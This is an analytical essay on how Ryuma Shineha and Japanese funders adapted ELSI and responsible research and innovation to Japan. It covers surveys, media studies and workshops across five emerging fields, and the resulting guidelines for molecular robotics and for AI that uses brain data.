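# Ryuma Shineha on adapting responsible research and innovation to Japan

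## ELSI, responsible research and innovation, and Japanese research policy

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is a framework for governing science. Researchers who follow it consider the purposes and likely effects of their work early, discuss them with people outside the research community, and change course if the discussion gives them reason to. RRI grew out of work on the ethical, legal and social issues of science (ELSI), which began in the United States in 1990, and European policymakers took it up in the 2010s. Japan imported ELSI first and RRI later, and Japanese funders now often write them together as "ELSI/RRI".

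Ryuma Shineha studies how these imported ideas can work in Japanese laboratories and funding programmes. He trained in the life sciences, received his doctorate from Kyoto University in 2011, and worked at Seijo University and Osaka University's ELSI centre before moving to Keio University. His main research theme, according to Keio University's profile *Ryuma Shineha*, is "responsible governance of science and technology".

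### From ELSI to RRI

The term ELSI comes from the Human Genome Project. James Watson, the Nobel laureate who led the project in the United States, proposed that a fixed share of its research money go to studying the issues the project would raise, such as patents on genetic information and the privacy of the people it came from. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public research funder, explains in its 2021 guide to ELSI for natural scientists, *自然科学系研究者のためのELSI解説*, that scientists also hoped to keep their autonomy by dealing with such issues before outsiders stepped in.

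The European Union funded similar work from 1994, using the word "aspects" instead of "issues". It turned to RRI in 2011, when the European Commission held a first workshop on the idea and René von Schomberg edited an influential volume on it. Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, then made RRI a concern for all its activities and divided it into six "keys": governance, ethics, open access, gender equality, public engagement and science education.

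In the conference paper *萌芽的科学技術に関わるELSI／RRIアセスメントのアプローチ構築* (2021), on assessing emerging technologies, Shineha adopts a different definition, which Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten gave in 2013. They defined responsible innovation as taking care of the future through "collective stewardship of science and innovation in the ...", and divided it into four dimensions: anticipation, inclusion, responsiveness and reflexivity.

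A failed Japanese experiment can illustrate all four. In 2014 a public research institute planned to install about 90 image sensors in the Osaka Station complex to analyse how crowds move. It had settled the legal questions, but civic groups protested about privacy, so the institute instead filmed consenting extras at night in areas closed to the public.

- Anticipation is looking systematically at possible consequences while the research can still change. At Osaka Station, it would have meant working out beforehand that travellers might object to sensors the law allowed.
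- Inclusion is bringing outsiders, and their ways of seeing the problem, into the discussion. The institute could have planned the trial with passengers and civic groups, which JST thinks might have left it with fewer restrictions.
- Responsiveness is changing research, rules or plans in answer to what anticipation and inclusion bring up. The institute did redesign its trial, but only under protest.
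- Reflexivity is examining one's own assumptions, role and interests. Here the researchers would have asked why they had treated legal clearance as if it were public consent.

*ELSIからRRIへの展開から考える科学技術・イノベーションの変革*, a report by JST's think tank on the move from ELSI to RRI, gives the clearest Japanese account of how the two differ. People doing ELSI work start from a technology and try to identify and handle the issues it creates in society, whereas people doing RRI start from the kind of society they want and work backwards, treating research as a means to it and changing how research is done where it does not fit. The guiding question shifts from how to solve the problems technology has produced to what better research and innovation would be. In practice the two overlap heavily, though RRI puts more weight on working with companies, on standards and certification before products reach the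 market, and on building ethics or privacy into a design from the start.

Enomoto (2025) questions whether RRI is broader than ELSI. *ELSI／RRI概念を工学する*, a conceptual study from the Osaka centre, distinguishes three meanings of "ELSI": the issues themselves, any activity that deals with them, and the particular projects that Western funders supported from 1990 into the 2000s. Critics who call ELSI outdated usually mean those projects. RRI is narrower than ELSI in the second sense, because it prescribes both an attitude (the four dimensions) and a set of targets (the keys). Enomoto also points out that the keys came from the action lines of an earlier EU programme. The dimensions are therefore easier to apply outside the EU than the keys, and they are the part of the framework that Shineha builds on.

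"Post-ELSI" also has more than one meaning. Many writers use it as another name for RRI. Shineha takes it from British research on synthetic biology, where it describes a working relationship in which social scientists and humanities scholars become "co-producers of knowledge" with the scientists, and both groups reflect on the research together. A project could therefore examine every relevant ethical and legal issue and still not count as post-ELSI if the social scientists only commented from outside on decisions the scientists had already made.

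RRI has had mixed success in Europe too. In a survey that JST cites, only about a quarter of researchers with Horizon 2020 grants said they were familiar with it, so Japan was importing a framework that had not yet reached most European laboratories. The regulation for the successor programme, Horizon Europe, mentions RRI once, in its preamble. Some advocates think this dilutes RRI, but Enomoto disagrees because applicants now have to address RRI concerns across the whole programme.

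### How ELSI entered Japanese policy

Japanese projects addressed ELSI before any general policy required them to. A government programme on medicine tailored to patients' genes, begun in 2003, set up an ELSI working group, the first in a large state-led project.

ELSI then entered general policy through the Science and Technology Basic Plans, the five-year plans in which the government sets its research priorities. The third plan, which started in 2006, had a section on "responsible" efforts to deal with ELSI, and the fourth and fifth plans also had sections on ELSI. The sixth, for 2021 to 2025, had no separate section but referred to ELSI throughout. In it the government called for attention to ELSI from the early stages of research, citizen participation, and more funding from fiscal 2021 for work that combines the natural sciences with the humanities and social sciences. The plan calls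 this combination *sōgōchi*, roughly "comprehensive knowledge". The plan reflected a 2020 change in the law, when parliament amended the Basic Law on science and technology to cover innovation and to include the humanities, which the original law had left out.

The Moonshot programme, through which the government funds high-risk research towards goals for 2050, turned these general statements into procedures. An ELSI subcommittee advises the programme directors, and each project examines its own ELSI under its director's supervision. Some parts of the programme also require applicants to build ELSI into the research design, as Matsuo, Hagino and colleagues (2026) report in *Achieving bottom-up ethical, legal, and societal implications and responsible research and innovation*. One Moonshot project, on avatars that people control remotely, held study meetings on questions such as who owns a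 shared skill and who is legally responsible when one person operates several avatars.

Most of the dedicated research money has come through RISTEX, JST's Research Institute of Science and Technology for Society. Its programme on people and information technology, HITE, supported research on designing technologies and institutions together, so that artificial intelligence, robots and networked devices would develop with public understanding and around human needs. RInCA (Responsible Innovation with Conscience and Agility) followed in fiscal 2020 and covers a wider range of technologies. According to JST's *Message from Program Supervisor*, it aims to develop practical models of collaboration in which researchers look for ELSI from the early stages and quickly share what they learn with the people developing the technology. Grantees are also expected to ask why a technology is needed and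 what values it should serve. Projects run for up to three and a half years and receive at most about 12 million yen a year in direct costs. Shineha's project, on what he calls RRI assessment, was in the first round and ran from September 2020 to March 2024, according to Karasawa's list of RInCA projects.

RInCA's two names show that, of the imported terms, ELSI was better established in Japan than RRI. The English name refers to responsible innovation, while the Japanese title describes comprehensive, practical research on ELSI and omits RRI. JST acknowledges that its staff designed the programme with RRI in mind when few people in Japan knew the term.

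RRI had been introduced to Japan several times. An advisory council to the economy ministry used the phrase "responsible innovation" in 2007. Yoshizawa (2013), in *Responsible Research and Innovation*, presented the European debate to Japanese readers under the subtitle "Beyond ELSI", and in 2015 a council of the science ministry recommended RRI by name. But ELSI had entered the Basic Plans five years before the European Commission took up RRI, and each new plan included it again.

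ELSI probably also suited the government's purposes better than RRI. From the mid-2000s, policymakers increasingly wanted research to reach society as innovation, and they treated ELSI as problems to remove. A ministry can refer these problems to ethicists and lawyers without changing the research plan, whereas RRI would open the plan itself to discussion. Matsuo and colleagues say that people in Japan often use the two terms interchangeably, which would make the choice of term matter less. But they also find that many people understand ELSI narrowly, as research misconduct in some settings, bioethics in medicine, and public acceptance in agriculture. These narrow readings leave out most of what RRI adds.

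### From brake to steering wheel

Scientists had come to associate ELSI with extra work. In its 2021 guide, JST concedes that they had encountered it mainly as ethics review, compliance, compulsory training and outreach, which could look to them like tightening regulation. The think tank wrote the guide primarily for Moonshot researchers, who now had to deal with ELSI. The guide's central metaphor is that ELSI is the steering wheel of research rather than the brake, and that scientists themselves should be holding it.

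Most of the argument appeals to scientists' own interests. JST cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists met to discuss guidelines for their own work on recombinant DNA, as evidence that researchers who make rules early keep more of their freedom. It uses genetically modified crops as a warning, because public worry about safety and the environment hampered field trials in Japan. JST cautions against attributing this resistance to ignorance, since farmers and retailers may have good economic reasons to avoid a crop that consumers distrust, even where there is no scientific risk. JST's later report adds the case of a surgeon in Sapporo who performed Japan's first heart transplant in 1968 and faced a criminal complaint after the patient died 83 days later. Prosecutors did not charge him, but transplants from brain-dead donors reportedly stopped for about thirty years, until parliament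 passed a law on them in 1997. JST blames the lack of legislation and public debate beforehand.

These cases are a good argument for starting ELSI work early, but weaker evidence that doing so speeds research up, because they show only what happened without it. Describing ELSI as a steering wheel rather than a brake also leaves out the possibility that some technologies deserve to be stopped. RInCA's managers too reject the idea of ELSI as a brake and prefer "navigator", but they add that the work should not presume that a technology will go into use. Without that proviso, ELSI work could easily become what critics call "ELSIfication", a seal of approval for decisions already made.

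### Shineha's case for responsible governance

JST's guide draws repeatedly on Shineha's 2020 textbook, *責任ある科学技術ガバナンス概論* (an introduction to the responsible governance of science and technology). He outlined the book in slides for a July 2020 talk, *萌芽的科学技術を巡るELSI/RRI議題の洞察* (Shineha, 2020). The first of its three parts covers science policy in Japan and abroad and structural problems in how institutions evaluate research. The second covers communication between science and society, including the media and the different perspectives people bring to a technology such as genetically modified crops. The third covers ELSI, the wider impacts of research, and RRI, which he calls an "experiment".

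In Shineha's view, a funder cannot make governance responsible just by adding an ethics module to a finished research programme, because responsible governance also depends on how policymakers set priorities, what evaluators reward and whose concerns are heard. In the slides, he asks who should foresee the varied impacts of research across such different fields, and how. He answers that researchers should compile and share lessons from earlier controversies and pay attention to the gap between their own concerns and the public's. He also wants people from many backgrounds to help set the agenda for discussion. Scientists should still govern themselves, but in a way that goes beyond Asilomar, and policymakers should identify the institutional obstacles.

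For a survey reported in the textbook, Shineha examined the websites of 133 Japanese learned societies in basic biology in late 2017, looking for signs of ELSI or RRI activity. He found references to researchers' social responsibility or conscience on 54.5 per cent of the sites, to communication with society on 49.2 per cent, and to conflicts of interest on 11.3 per cent. He found none to dual use, the possibility that others will turn civilian research to military or harmful ends. A society may discuss a subject without mentioning it on its website, but the complete absence is still striking in a field whose methods can be misused.

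Shineha saw more progress two years after the textbook. In *The Present and Future of Studies and Practices on Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues*, his introduction to a special issue of a Japanese science policy journal, Shineha (2022) called ELSI and RRI essential to science policy and to "a better ecosystem for knowledge production". He noted that the seven articles included contributions from working scientists and engineers and reports of joint research with companies. He took this as the "budding of a new movement", but acknowledged that seven articles could only sketch the field. Authors who volunteer for such an issue are also likely to be already convinced that ELSI and RRI matter. In 2026, Matsuo and colleagues still describe ELSI efforts in Japan as largely sporadic and say that the research community has yet to take ownership of them.

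On 27 March 2026 the cabinet adopted the seventh Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office's *科学技術・イノベーション基本計画* (2026), which covers fiscal 2026 to 2030. It is the first Basic Plan to promote research on dual-use technologies, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Promote R&D for Dual-Use Goods Technology* (2026). Dual-use research was the only subject in Shineha's survey that none of the 133 societies had mentioned. The plan also raises the target for combined public and private investment from 120 to 180 trillion yen. In its overview, the Cabinet Office lists closer links between science and national security among the plan's six pillars, along with the revival of basic science and a sharper focus on selected technologies.

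## Anticipation and inclusion: finding the issues in five fields of research

Japanese scientists were debating their responsibility to society long before RRI. In *責任ある研究とイノベーションとは*, Yuko Fujigaki (2023), who studies science, technology and society at the University of Tokyo, compares that debate with the European one. The Japanese debate centres on physicists and the atomic bomb, and on whether individual scientists foresaw or intended the results of their work. Anticipation in RRI also includes preparing for what may happen and acting on it. It makes responsibility collective, so problems in the research system require changes to the system as well as more conscientious scientists.

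Fujigaki's comparison shows why anticipation leads to inclusion. In the older view, scientists had a special duty to warn the public because they understood the bomb best. Advocates of RRI worry that research may affect society in ways scientists cannot predict, so they want other people to help predict those effects. Fujigaki had assumed that scholars everywhere thought first of physicists when discussing scientists' responsibility, but found this fairly peculiar to Japan. British writers also discuss the life sciences, where most of Shineha's cases lie.

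### The RRI assessment, step by step

Shineha's RInCA project tried to turn anticipation and inclusion into a procedure. It covered five fields:

- regenerative medicine, which uses living cells to repair the body;
- genome editing, which changes DNA at chosen points, and which the project studied mainly in food;
- molecular robotics, which builds small devices from DNA and other biological molecules;
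- synthetic biology, which designs and builds biological systems;
- neuroscience, including its combination with AI.

In the project's final report, *萌芽的科学技術をめぐる RRI アセスメントの体系化と実装*, Shineha divides the work into three steps. His team first identified the issues each field raises, using newspapers, surveys, published literature, interviews with scientists and workshops with the public. It then brought these issues to scientists and others for deliberation. Finally, it compared the fields to separate problems specific to one technology from those that recur.

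The first two steps were meant to overlap. Shineha's team gave the scientists its findings as they came in, and in molecular robotics it met researchers online for about an hour most Tuesdays. Shineha argues that earlier British and American exercises had not combined analysis and deliberation in this way across several fields, and so could not distinguish general lessons from local ones.

Each method misses something different. Newspapers show which views of a technology reach readers, but not what readers think of them. A survey can show how common an opinion is among respondents, but only if the researchers thought to ask about it. Workshop participants can raise an issue that nobody had listed, but a workshop cannot show how many other people share the concern.

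Interviews depend on which scientists agree to talk, but they can show how much views differ within a field. The team held seven long interviews during the project, or twelve counting those from the earlier HITE work. Researchers in molecular robotics and synthetic biology gave different answers when asked how they understood the boundary between living and non-living things. At an online round table in March 2022, four leading molecular roboticists differed in how far they identified with the idea of a "molecular robot" and how they understood the search for the origin of life as a goal. Four speakers cannot represent a field, but their disagreement is a reason not to rely on any one expert's forecast for it.

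### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

The newspaper study was the project's most systematic attempt to compare fields. Takeda, Komata and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of media coverage concerning the social implications*, collected 37,009 articles on genetic modification, regenerative medicine and brain science from four national dailies. They used text-mining software to find when the main topics changed, and divided the coverage up to 2020 into seven periods. They then coded a random sample of 1,805 articles by hand.

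The coders looked for seven framings of science: a useful instrument, a risk, a juggernaut that nobody can stop, a race between nations, something to govern, a matter of communication with the public, and a question of trust. One article could contain several framings or none.

Takeda and colleagues conclude that positive opinions dominate Japanese coverage because the instrumental framing was the most common in all three fields. That conclusion is a little too strong for genetic modification, where the instrumental framing appeared in 42.3 per cent of the articles and governance in 40.2 per cent. Governance was the most common framing between 1997 and 2005, a period that included the controversy over the safety and labelling of modified food. Most of the governance coverage concerned laws, committees and guidelines. Only 3.2 per cent of the articles raised ethical questions about the technology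 and its aims, and 0.9 per cent mentioned dual use, which Shineha had found on none of the learned societies' websites.

Articles on regenerative medicine tended to present regulation as necessary for Japan to promote the research, and to mention it alongside the field's usefulness and Japan's place in international competition. The exception was 2014, when researchers announced a new way of making stem cells, known as STAP, and the work was found to involve misconduct. A third of that year's sampled articles on regenerative medicine questioned the integrity of the research system.

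In brain science, the instrumental framing dominated throughout, and the range of framings narrowed over time. Journalists often applied findings about the brain to subjects such as education. Shineha's 2021 conference paper describes a media boom in the 2000s, when there were high hopes for using brain science in teaching and in treating disabilities. It suggests examining these hopes for implicit eugenic assumptions.

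Takeda and colleagues call much of the ethical discussion "superficial and ritualistic". Articles on regenerative medicine, for example, predicted or called for an ethical debate without engaging in one. Japanese science journalists who discussed the team's preliminary results said one reason was that scholars in the humanities and social sciences, when asked for comment, often replied with resignation that some things cannot be disputed in the face of scientific progress. If so, the scholars expected to supply ELSI expertise share the juggernaut view.

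Takeda and colleagues report that two coders agreed only moderately on the juggernaut framing after correcting for chance, and attribute this to the framing's rarity. They also found no correlation between the fields in the diversity of framings, and infer that coverage of each field developed independently. But with at most seven periods to compare, they could have detected only a very strong correlation. More fundamentally, they had to choose fields that newspapers had covered heavily for over twenty years. Newspaper analysis is therefore least useful for young fields such as molecular robotics, even though anticipation could still make the most difference there.

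### What scientists and the public want to discuss

Surveys can reach people whose concerns never get into the newspapers. Before the RInCA project began, Shineha, Inoue and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attitudes on Communication Toward Stem Cell Research*, compared 2,160 members of the public with 1,115 members of the Japanese Society for Regenerative Medicine. The scientists were more interested in the science, while the public was more interested in what would happen once treatments were in use: what care would cost, how risks and accidents would be handled, and who would be liable. Scientists planning a public event by themselves might well spend most of it on questions that few in the audience had.

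Shineha, Takeda and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative analysis of attitudes toward genome-edited food among Japanese public*, made a similar comparison in early 2020 with 4,000 members of the public and 398 experts. Members of the public chose three topics they wanted to know about, and experts chose three they wanted to tell the public about.

| Topic | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 66.4% | 60.3% |
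| Safety measures | 47.8% | 54.0% |
| How genome editing works | 41.4% | 60.3% |
| Why it is needed | 41.1% | 50.0% |
| Benefits | 34.5% | 77.9% |
| Cost | 23.2% | 6.5% |
| Industrial possibilities | 11.2% | 41.7% |

The public and the experts had the same top five topics, but the experts ranked benefits first and the public ranked them fifth. They also disagreed about regulation. 55.1 per cent of the public wanted standards that bring risk as close to zero as possible, while 79.6 per cent of the experts preferred "scientifically reasonable" ones. They were closer on labelling, which about half the experts and two-thirds of the public wanted to be compulsory.

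When asked whether they agreed with eating genome-edited food, 60.8 per cent of public respondents were undecided. Shineha and colleagues call this a "wait-and-watch" attitude and contrast it with the clearly negative response to genetically modified food in earlier Japanese studies. Opinions may have changed since, because genome-edited tomatoes and fish went on sale in Japan after the survey.

The team also ran an online survey of about 5,000 people on five alternative proteins: insects, plant-based meat, cultured meat, alternative dairy products and microalgae. *Comparison of public attitudes toward five alternative proteins in Japan* (Takeda, Yazawa and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. Respondents associated insects with negative adjectives, and the other four with relatively favourable ones such as "sustainable" and "moral". A single question about "new foods" would have hidden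 that difference. People with a strong interest in science tended to have more definite impressions of every protein except insects.

*A comparative analysis of attitudes toward stem cell research and regenerative medicine* (Shineha, Inoue and Yashiro, 2022) extended the comparison to six countries, using a September 2018 survey of 100 people each in Japan, South Korea, the United States, Britain, Germany and France. Of the Japanese respondents, 47 per cent chose the cost of care as a topic they wanted to know about, but only 9 per cent chose benefits, compared with 56 per cent of British respondents. In deciding whether to accept regenerative medicine, Japanese respondents cared most about whether experts could deal with risks and accidents. French respondents put more weight on the credibility of the institutions doing the research, and British respondents on whether regulation could prevent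 misuse.

Trust in what experts said about safety was low in Japan and South Korea, at 9 and 6 per cent, compared with 20 to 29 per cent elsewhere. Shineha and colleagues point out that both countries had suffered major scandals over fabricated stem cell research. The scandals could plausibly explain the low trust, but the survey could not test this.

These figures are weak evidence about whole populations. The researchers recruited only university graduates, to reduce differences in education between the countries, and their respondents had relatively high incomes. Even in a random sample of 100 people, a percentage could be off by about ten points in either direction. An error of that size could explain many of the smaller differences, but not the gap between Japan and Britain over benefits. Shineha and colleagues call the work a pilot study, and it is best used as a source of questions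 for a larger one.

### What workshops can add

At the project's workshop on genome-edited food, held in the 2021 fiscal year, participants made many comments about risks, benefits, regulation and labelling. They also kept using the word "natural", but with several meanings. The team followed this up with 12 people in online focus groups of three. Before each 90-minute session, participants sent in pictures that suggested "natural" and "unnatural" vegetables to them, and then explained their choices.

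Shineha thinks people used "unnatural" to express unease about how new a technology was. If he is right, scientists will not reassure them by explaining that mutations also occur in nature, because that answers a different objection. Twelve people are enough to suggest this interpretation but far too few to confirm it.

Few people have heard of molecular robots, so the team analysed records of public dialogues about them. It identified 18 framings of the issues, some about science in general and others specific to these devices. One framing, the "life course" of a molecular robot, sorts questions by the stage of the robot's existence at which they arise. Molecular roboticists thought highly of it, presumably because it connects public concerns to things they design. Other framings link the robots to older controversies, such as genetic modification and food safety, where researchers can look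 for problems they may meet later.

The best example of an issue that specialists could easily have missed comes from regenerative medicine, before the RInCA project. In *Theoretical and Practical Study for new RRI Framework*, the summary of a project that ran from fiscal 2017 to 2020, Shineha describes a citizen workshop on regenerative medicine and society. His colleagues ran the workshop with a graduate programme at Osaka University, using a discussion tool they had prepared. Participants asked about the cost of treatment, compensation if something went wrong, and unequal access, much the same concerns as in the surveys. But they also worried that if regenerative medicine helped people live longer, they would have to work for longer.

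The participants assumed that if the treatment worked, people's working lives would lengthen along with their healthy ones. A medical researcher would normally count the extra healthy years as the benefit, to be weighed against risk and cost, but whether they leave a person better off would then depend partly on who decides how they are spent. The participants did not dispute that the treatment might work. Their objection concerns work and welfare, so a safer or cheaper therapy would not meet it. Shineha concludes that getting the most out of regenerative medicine requires discussing public and welfare policy alongside the research.

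The example also shows why he combines methods. In the six-country survey, respondents chose from topics such as risk, cost, ethical issues and national policy, but no option clearly covered a worry about having to work until 80. The workshop revealed this worry, but Shineha does not report how many people attended or how many shared it. The natural next step would be to ask a larger sample. Anticipation in Fujigaki's sense would also require somebody to act on the answer, and stem cell researchers could not do this alone because they do not set the retirement age.

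### Common concerns and different framings

Shineha's main result is that two concerns recur in every field: how to manage the high expectations placed on new research, and how to build governance that can adapt as the research develops. The issues people think governance should focus on vary by field. In regenerative medicine, for instance, the public emphasised accidents, liability and misuse. Respondents to the survey on genome-edited food were less concerned with those issues and more concerned with how serious and how likely the risks were.

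The evidence is better for the differences than for the common concerns. Shineha and his colleagues based their questions about genome-edited food on those they had used for regenerative medicine, so the contrast in the answers probably reflects the technologies at least partly. But the interest in governance comes partly from the design, because the researchers included governance among the framings they coded and the options they offered.

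The final report's cross-field comparison also covers only three of the five fields: regenerative medicine, genome-edited food and neuroscience. For molecular robotics and synthetic biology, Shineha relies more on interviews, meetings and dialogues. Many of the same researchers work in both, so synthetic biology is not a fully independent case. Still, based on this result, a funder could reasonably ask every field to follow the same procedure for finding issues, but should not expect one checklist of issues to fit them all.

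### How inclusive was the process?

Small groups can be valuable because inclusion concerns how issues are framed as well as who takes part, and a single participant is enough to raise working life as an issue. Self-selection is a more serious problem than group size. The team spoke to visitors over eight days at Miraikan, the national museum of emerging science in Tokyo, and for two more days at a science festival. People who distrust science are probably less likely to visit either.

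Their absence could distort the list of issues as well as the percentages. In the genome-editing survey, 55.5 per cent of those who agreed they could trust experts on safety chose scientific validation as an important condition for accepting the food, compared with 6.8 per cent of those who strongly disagreed. Distrustful respondents were also more likely to want information about ethical issues. A team that mostly meets people who trust scientists will therefore hear a lot about evidence and may miss other objections.

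The scientists were self-selected too. Shineha had expected experts to avoid discussing controversial subjects, but had less trouble than he feared because he had already built trust with researchers in these fields. He admits that controversial topics still deter people. For the genome-editing survey, the team recruited experts through the mailing lists of a learned society and related groups, and they warn against treating the volunteers as representative.

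Even people who took part did so on unequal terms. When Shineha's colleagues filmed conversations at Miraikan, they noticed that visitors could take the scientists' expertise for granted, whereas the scientists had to guess what each visitor knew from clues such as age and education. Wrong guesses could lead to misunderstandings. The title of the Miraikan event was also a question about how visitors would use a molecular robot, which assumes that somebody should use one. In November 2022, the Japanese Society for Regenerative Medicine organised an online workshop for secondary school pupils. Its title left more room for refusal, because the question was whether it is all right to create human "life".

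Shineha concludes from related work on COVID-19 that governing science responsibly requires close attention to social vulnerability. His surveys are poorly suited to that task because the online panel on genome-edited food had above-average incomes and the six-country study excluded everyone without a university degree.

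## Responsiveness: rules for molecular robots and for AI that uses brain data

Showing responsiveness takes evidence that a consultation changed a rule or a research plan, because almost any guideline that follows a consultation looks like a response to it. Shineha says his team's work contributed to new guidelines in molecular robotics and neuroscience. Molecular roboticists wrote rules for themselves long before they had a product. In neuroscience, a government-backed committee wrote advice for companies on a technology already in commercial use.

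### Lessons from earlier controversies

The work on molecular robots began under HITE. *Responsible innovation in molecular robotics in Japan* (Yoshizawa, van Est and colleagues, 2018), which Shineha co-wrote, first reviews how Japan had handled earlier technologies. In the mid-1990s, newspapers were favourable to genetic modification and experts saw no need for public debate, until consumer campaigns in 1999 and 2000 changed their minds. The government acted early on nanomaterials, but not very well. In 2008, after studies found hazards in one type of carbon nanotube, it adopted precautionary policies without making its reasons clear or considering the effects on development. Synthetic biologists did better, involving social scientists in their discussions from 2007.

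Yoshizawa and his co-authors identified three challenges from this history: finding the right experts and stakeholders, keeping regulation up to date, and getting scientists and citizens to talk to each other. They judged that their activities in 2017 and 2018 had addressed only the first.

Those activities were mostly workshops for experts. At one, in January 2017, a dozen participants discussed whether someone could lower an ethnic group's birth rate by combining molecular robots with gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a population. Some of the roboticists called the scenario unrealistic, while the social scientists tended to find it plausible. At another, in February 2018, experts listed futures they wanted to avoid, including military use, a widening gap between ethics guidelines and practice, and a moratorium on research.

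The team also searched a month of Japanese tweets for eight related terms and found only 171 matches, most often about "nanorobots", a familiar gadget in science fiction. The roboticists could therefore write rules before a controversy began, but they had little public opinion to respond to.

### From ethical principles to research guidelines

The HITE project drafted ethical principles for molecular robotics. The research community revised them, and the project's leader, Akihiko Konagaya, published them in 2020. Komiya, Shineha and Kawahara (2022), in *Practice of responsible research and innovation*, see the creation and acceptance of the principles as "the emergence of scientific autonomy". Komiya is a molecular roboticist, and both he and Shineha worked on the field's later guidelines, so their assessment is not neutral.

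Komiya then led a second RInCA project, from October 2021 to March 2025, to turn the general principles into guidance for research. He describes the work in his final report, *研究者の自治に基づく分子ロボット技術のRRI実践モデルの構築* (Komiya, 2025). Shineha's team helped with the drafting.

One change was that the roboticists became willing to discuss self-replication and genome editing, which they had treated as taboo for ethical reasons. During the pandemic, doctors gave people mRNA vaccines, which Komiya compares to artificial viruses, and regulators approved viruses that attack cancer cells. He argues that the field could no longer avoid weighing the risks and benefits of such functions. The drafting group therefore discussed the conditions under which basic research on them could go ahead. It drew partly on an online workshop in January 2022, where ten people, including farmers, discussed molecular robots that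 edit genes. The change was mainly a response to events in medicine, and it opened the way to more research.

Farmers made the more telling contribution by getting the roboticists to see how important traceability is. People need to be able to follow these robots, which are too small to see, from production through use to disposal. Komiya admits that the basic researchers had not recognised this, and he now thinks they must develop ways of tracing the robots before anyone uses them. This is the best evidence in either field that outsiders changed scientists' view of what they had to do. A working method of tracing would show that the research had changed too.

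The project also dropped the idea of testing molecular robots on farms in Hokkaido for the time being and limited the work to an experimental plot at the Institute of Science Tokyo. Komiya attributes the decision to constraints such as regulation and the way farm produce is distributed, and does not give farmers' objections as a reason. The change may therefore not be an example of responsiveness, although it looks like one.

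The team finished the guidelines for basic research in fiscal 2023, later than planned because it wanted to discuss them repeatedly with the people who would use them. It presented them to about 120 people at the field's annual meeting in March 2024. Komiya says the community accepted them "to a certain extent" but has not yet absorbed the details, partly because the guidelines are much longer than the principles. When he wrote his report, the team was still arranging a permanent place for them online and preparing an English translation.

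The guidelines for medical uses are still a draft, which a working group of roboticists and medical ethicists is reviewing. For agricultural uses, the team has clarified the issues but reports no separate draft. It treats the two uses separately because their balance of risk and benefit differs, and because it did not want the ethical norms for one to hold back research on the other.

### Self-government and its limits

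Komiya's project relied on what he calls "researchers' autonomy", meaning that scientists examine the purposes of their work, write their own rules and consider forgoing research that does not serve those purposes. He argues that if other people write the rules, scientists may resent the restriction or leave the whole subject to ethicists. He also prefers guidelines to fixed rules, because nobody can yet foresee how people will use the robots.

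He does not want to repeat Asilomar, where in his account scientists concentrated on technical safety and gave ethics little weight. By the end of the project he had concluded that self-government works only in an open research community that includes scholars from the humanities and social sciences as members rather than outside advisers. This should bring in more criticism, but the people who write and interpret the guidelines still have a conflict of interest, because their careers depend on the research going ahead.

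Another problem is that the scientists who write the guidelines will probably not make the products. In *ELSI Consideration by Researchers in Advanced Science and Technology*, Komiya, Takinoue and Konagaya (2022) describe a "remaining issue", which is how basic researchers can pass on what they have learned to later developers. A company that makes a drug from molecular robots in ten years will not have heard the farmers explain traceability. The company may not be Japanese either, since Komiya believes that more researchers abroad are already aiming at applications.

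Three years later, Komiya still could not say whether the field's RRI work would last until its products reached the market. Interest varies among roboticists, and the work depends heavily on a few individuals. The medical guidelines may offer the best chance of handing the work on to others. The team plans to use the draft guidelines in joint research with medical researchers and revise them as that research proceeds, so some of the people developing a treatment would also help write the rules for it.

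### AI that estimates perception from brain data

Shineha also chaired a committee on AI that estimates what people perceive. The communications ministry and its research institute, NICT, set up the committee, which issued NICT's *Guidelines for Developing and Utilizing AI Technology that Uses Brain Data* and a Japanese version, *脳情報を活用し知覚情報等を推定するAI技術の開発・活用ガイドライン*, in January 2024.

Researchers build such a system by showing videos or advertisements to volunteers, typically 50 to 100 people, and recording their brain activity in a scanner. They train one model to predict brain activity from the features of a video, and another to infer from that activity what a person perceives, such as "green grass". A company can then run a new advertisement through the models without scanning anyone. If the developers add market data, such as advertisement click rates, the system can also predict consumers'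 behaviour. NICT cites a report by the IT company NTT Data that using AI to help make a television shopping programme raised the rate of incoming calls by 27.6 per cent. According to NICT, the technology could not yet read a person's beliefs or estimate brain states in real time.

The committee made eight sets of recommendations:

1. Consent: tell volunteers who will use their data, how and why, and get their agreement that it will be hard to remove from a model later.
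2. Data management: monitor the data from collection to use, disclose misuse promptly, and have an outside ethics committee review each stage.
3. Discrimination: consult specialists before modelling or publicising differences between the brains of particular groups.
4. Stereotypes: watch for effects such as reinforcing the idea that housework is for women, by marketing cleaning tools with a model built only from women's brains.
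5. Susceptible people: do not exploit traits such as a tendency to addiction.
6. Unconscious influence: get an independent ethical judgement before looking for stimuli that change people's values without their noticing.
7. Transparency: explain the system's accuracy and limits, and disclose its use on the company's website.
8. Access: make sure that useful services do not go only to the rich, since they may cost several times as much as services based on ordinary AI.

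Some of the detailed advice is firm. NICT says companies should not aim marketing specifically at people with conditions such as eating disorders, or use the technology in advertising that incites people against democracy or basic rights. It also suggests using the technology to protect people with an addiction, by checking beforehand whether an advertisement would increase their cravings. The advice on consent is weaker. Warning volunteers that they cannot easily withdraw their data is honest, but it does not make withdrawal easier.

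None of this is legally binding, and the guidelines do not limit what companies may agree in their contracts. Data protection law still applies, for instance to sensitive health information. The committee relies on companies to monitor for effects that nobody can yet predict and to share cases.

### What changed in the guidelines

Shineha says that his team's findings on neuroscience informed the guidelines. The team reviewed the ethical literature, surveyed the public and neuroscientists, held focus groups with experts, and ran public workshops on AI and the brain. He credits this work as a whole, without saying which findings shaped which provisions. The workshops held in Tokyo and Osaka in October 2023, on a future in which people control devices with their brainwaves, came too late to have much influence, and the team was still analysing the conversations when he wrote his report.

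The committee did revise its text. It met eight times in 2021 and 2022, and CiNet's *脳情報を活用し知覚情報を推定するAI技術等の社会受容性確保に向けた調査研究* (2023), a summary from NICT's brain research centre, lists the headings of the resulting draft. In the final version, the committee changed "consideration" to "consideration and actions" in four headings and added a promise of fairness and inclusion to the one on access. It also narrowed two headings. The one on influence over consumers' values now covers only influence they are unaware of, and the one on transparency no longer mentions exaggerated claims, although the text below it still warns against them. These changes do not show whether the committee was responding to the public's concerns.

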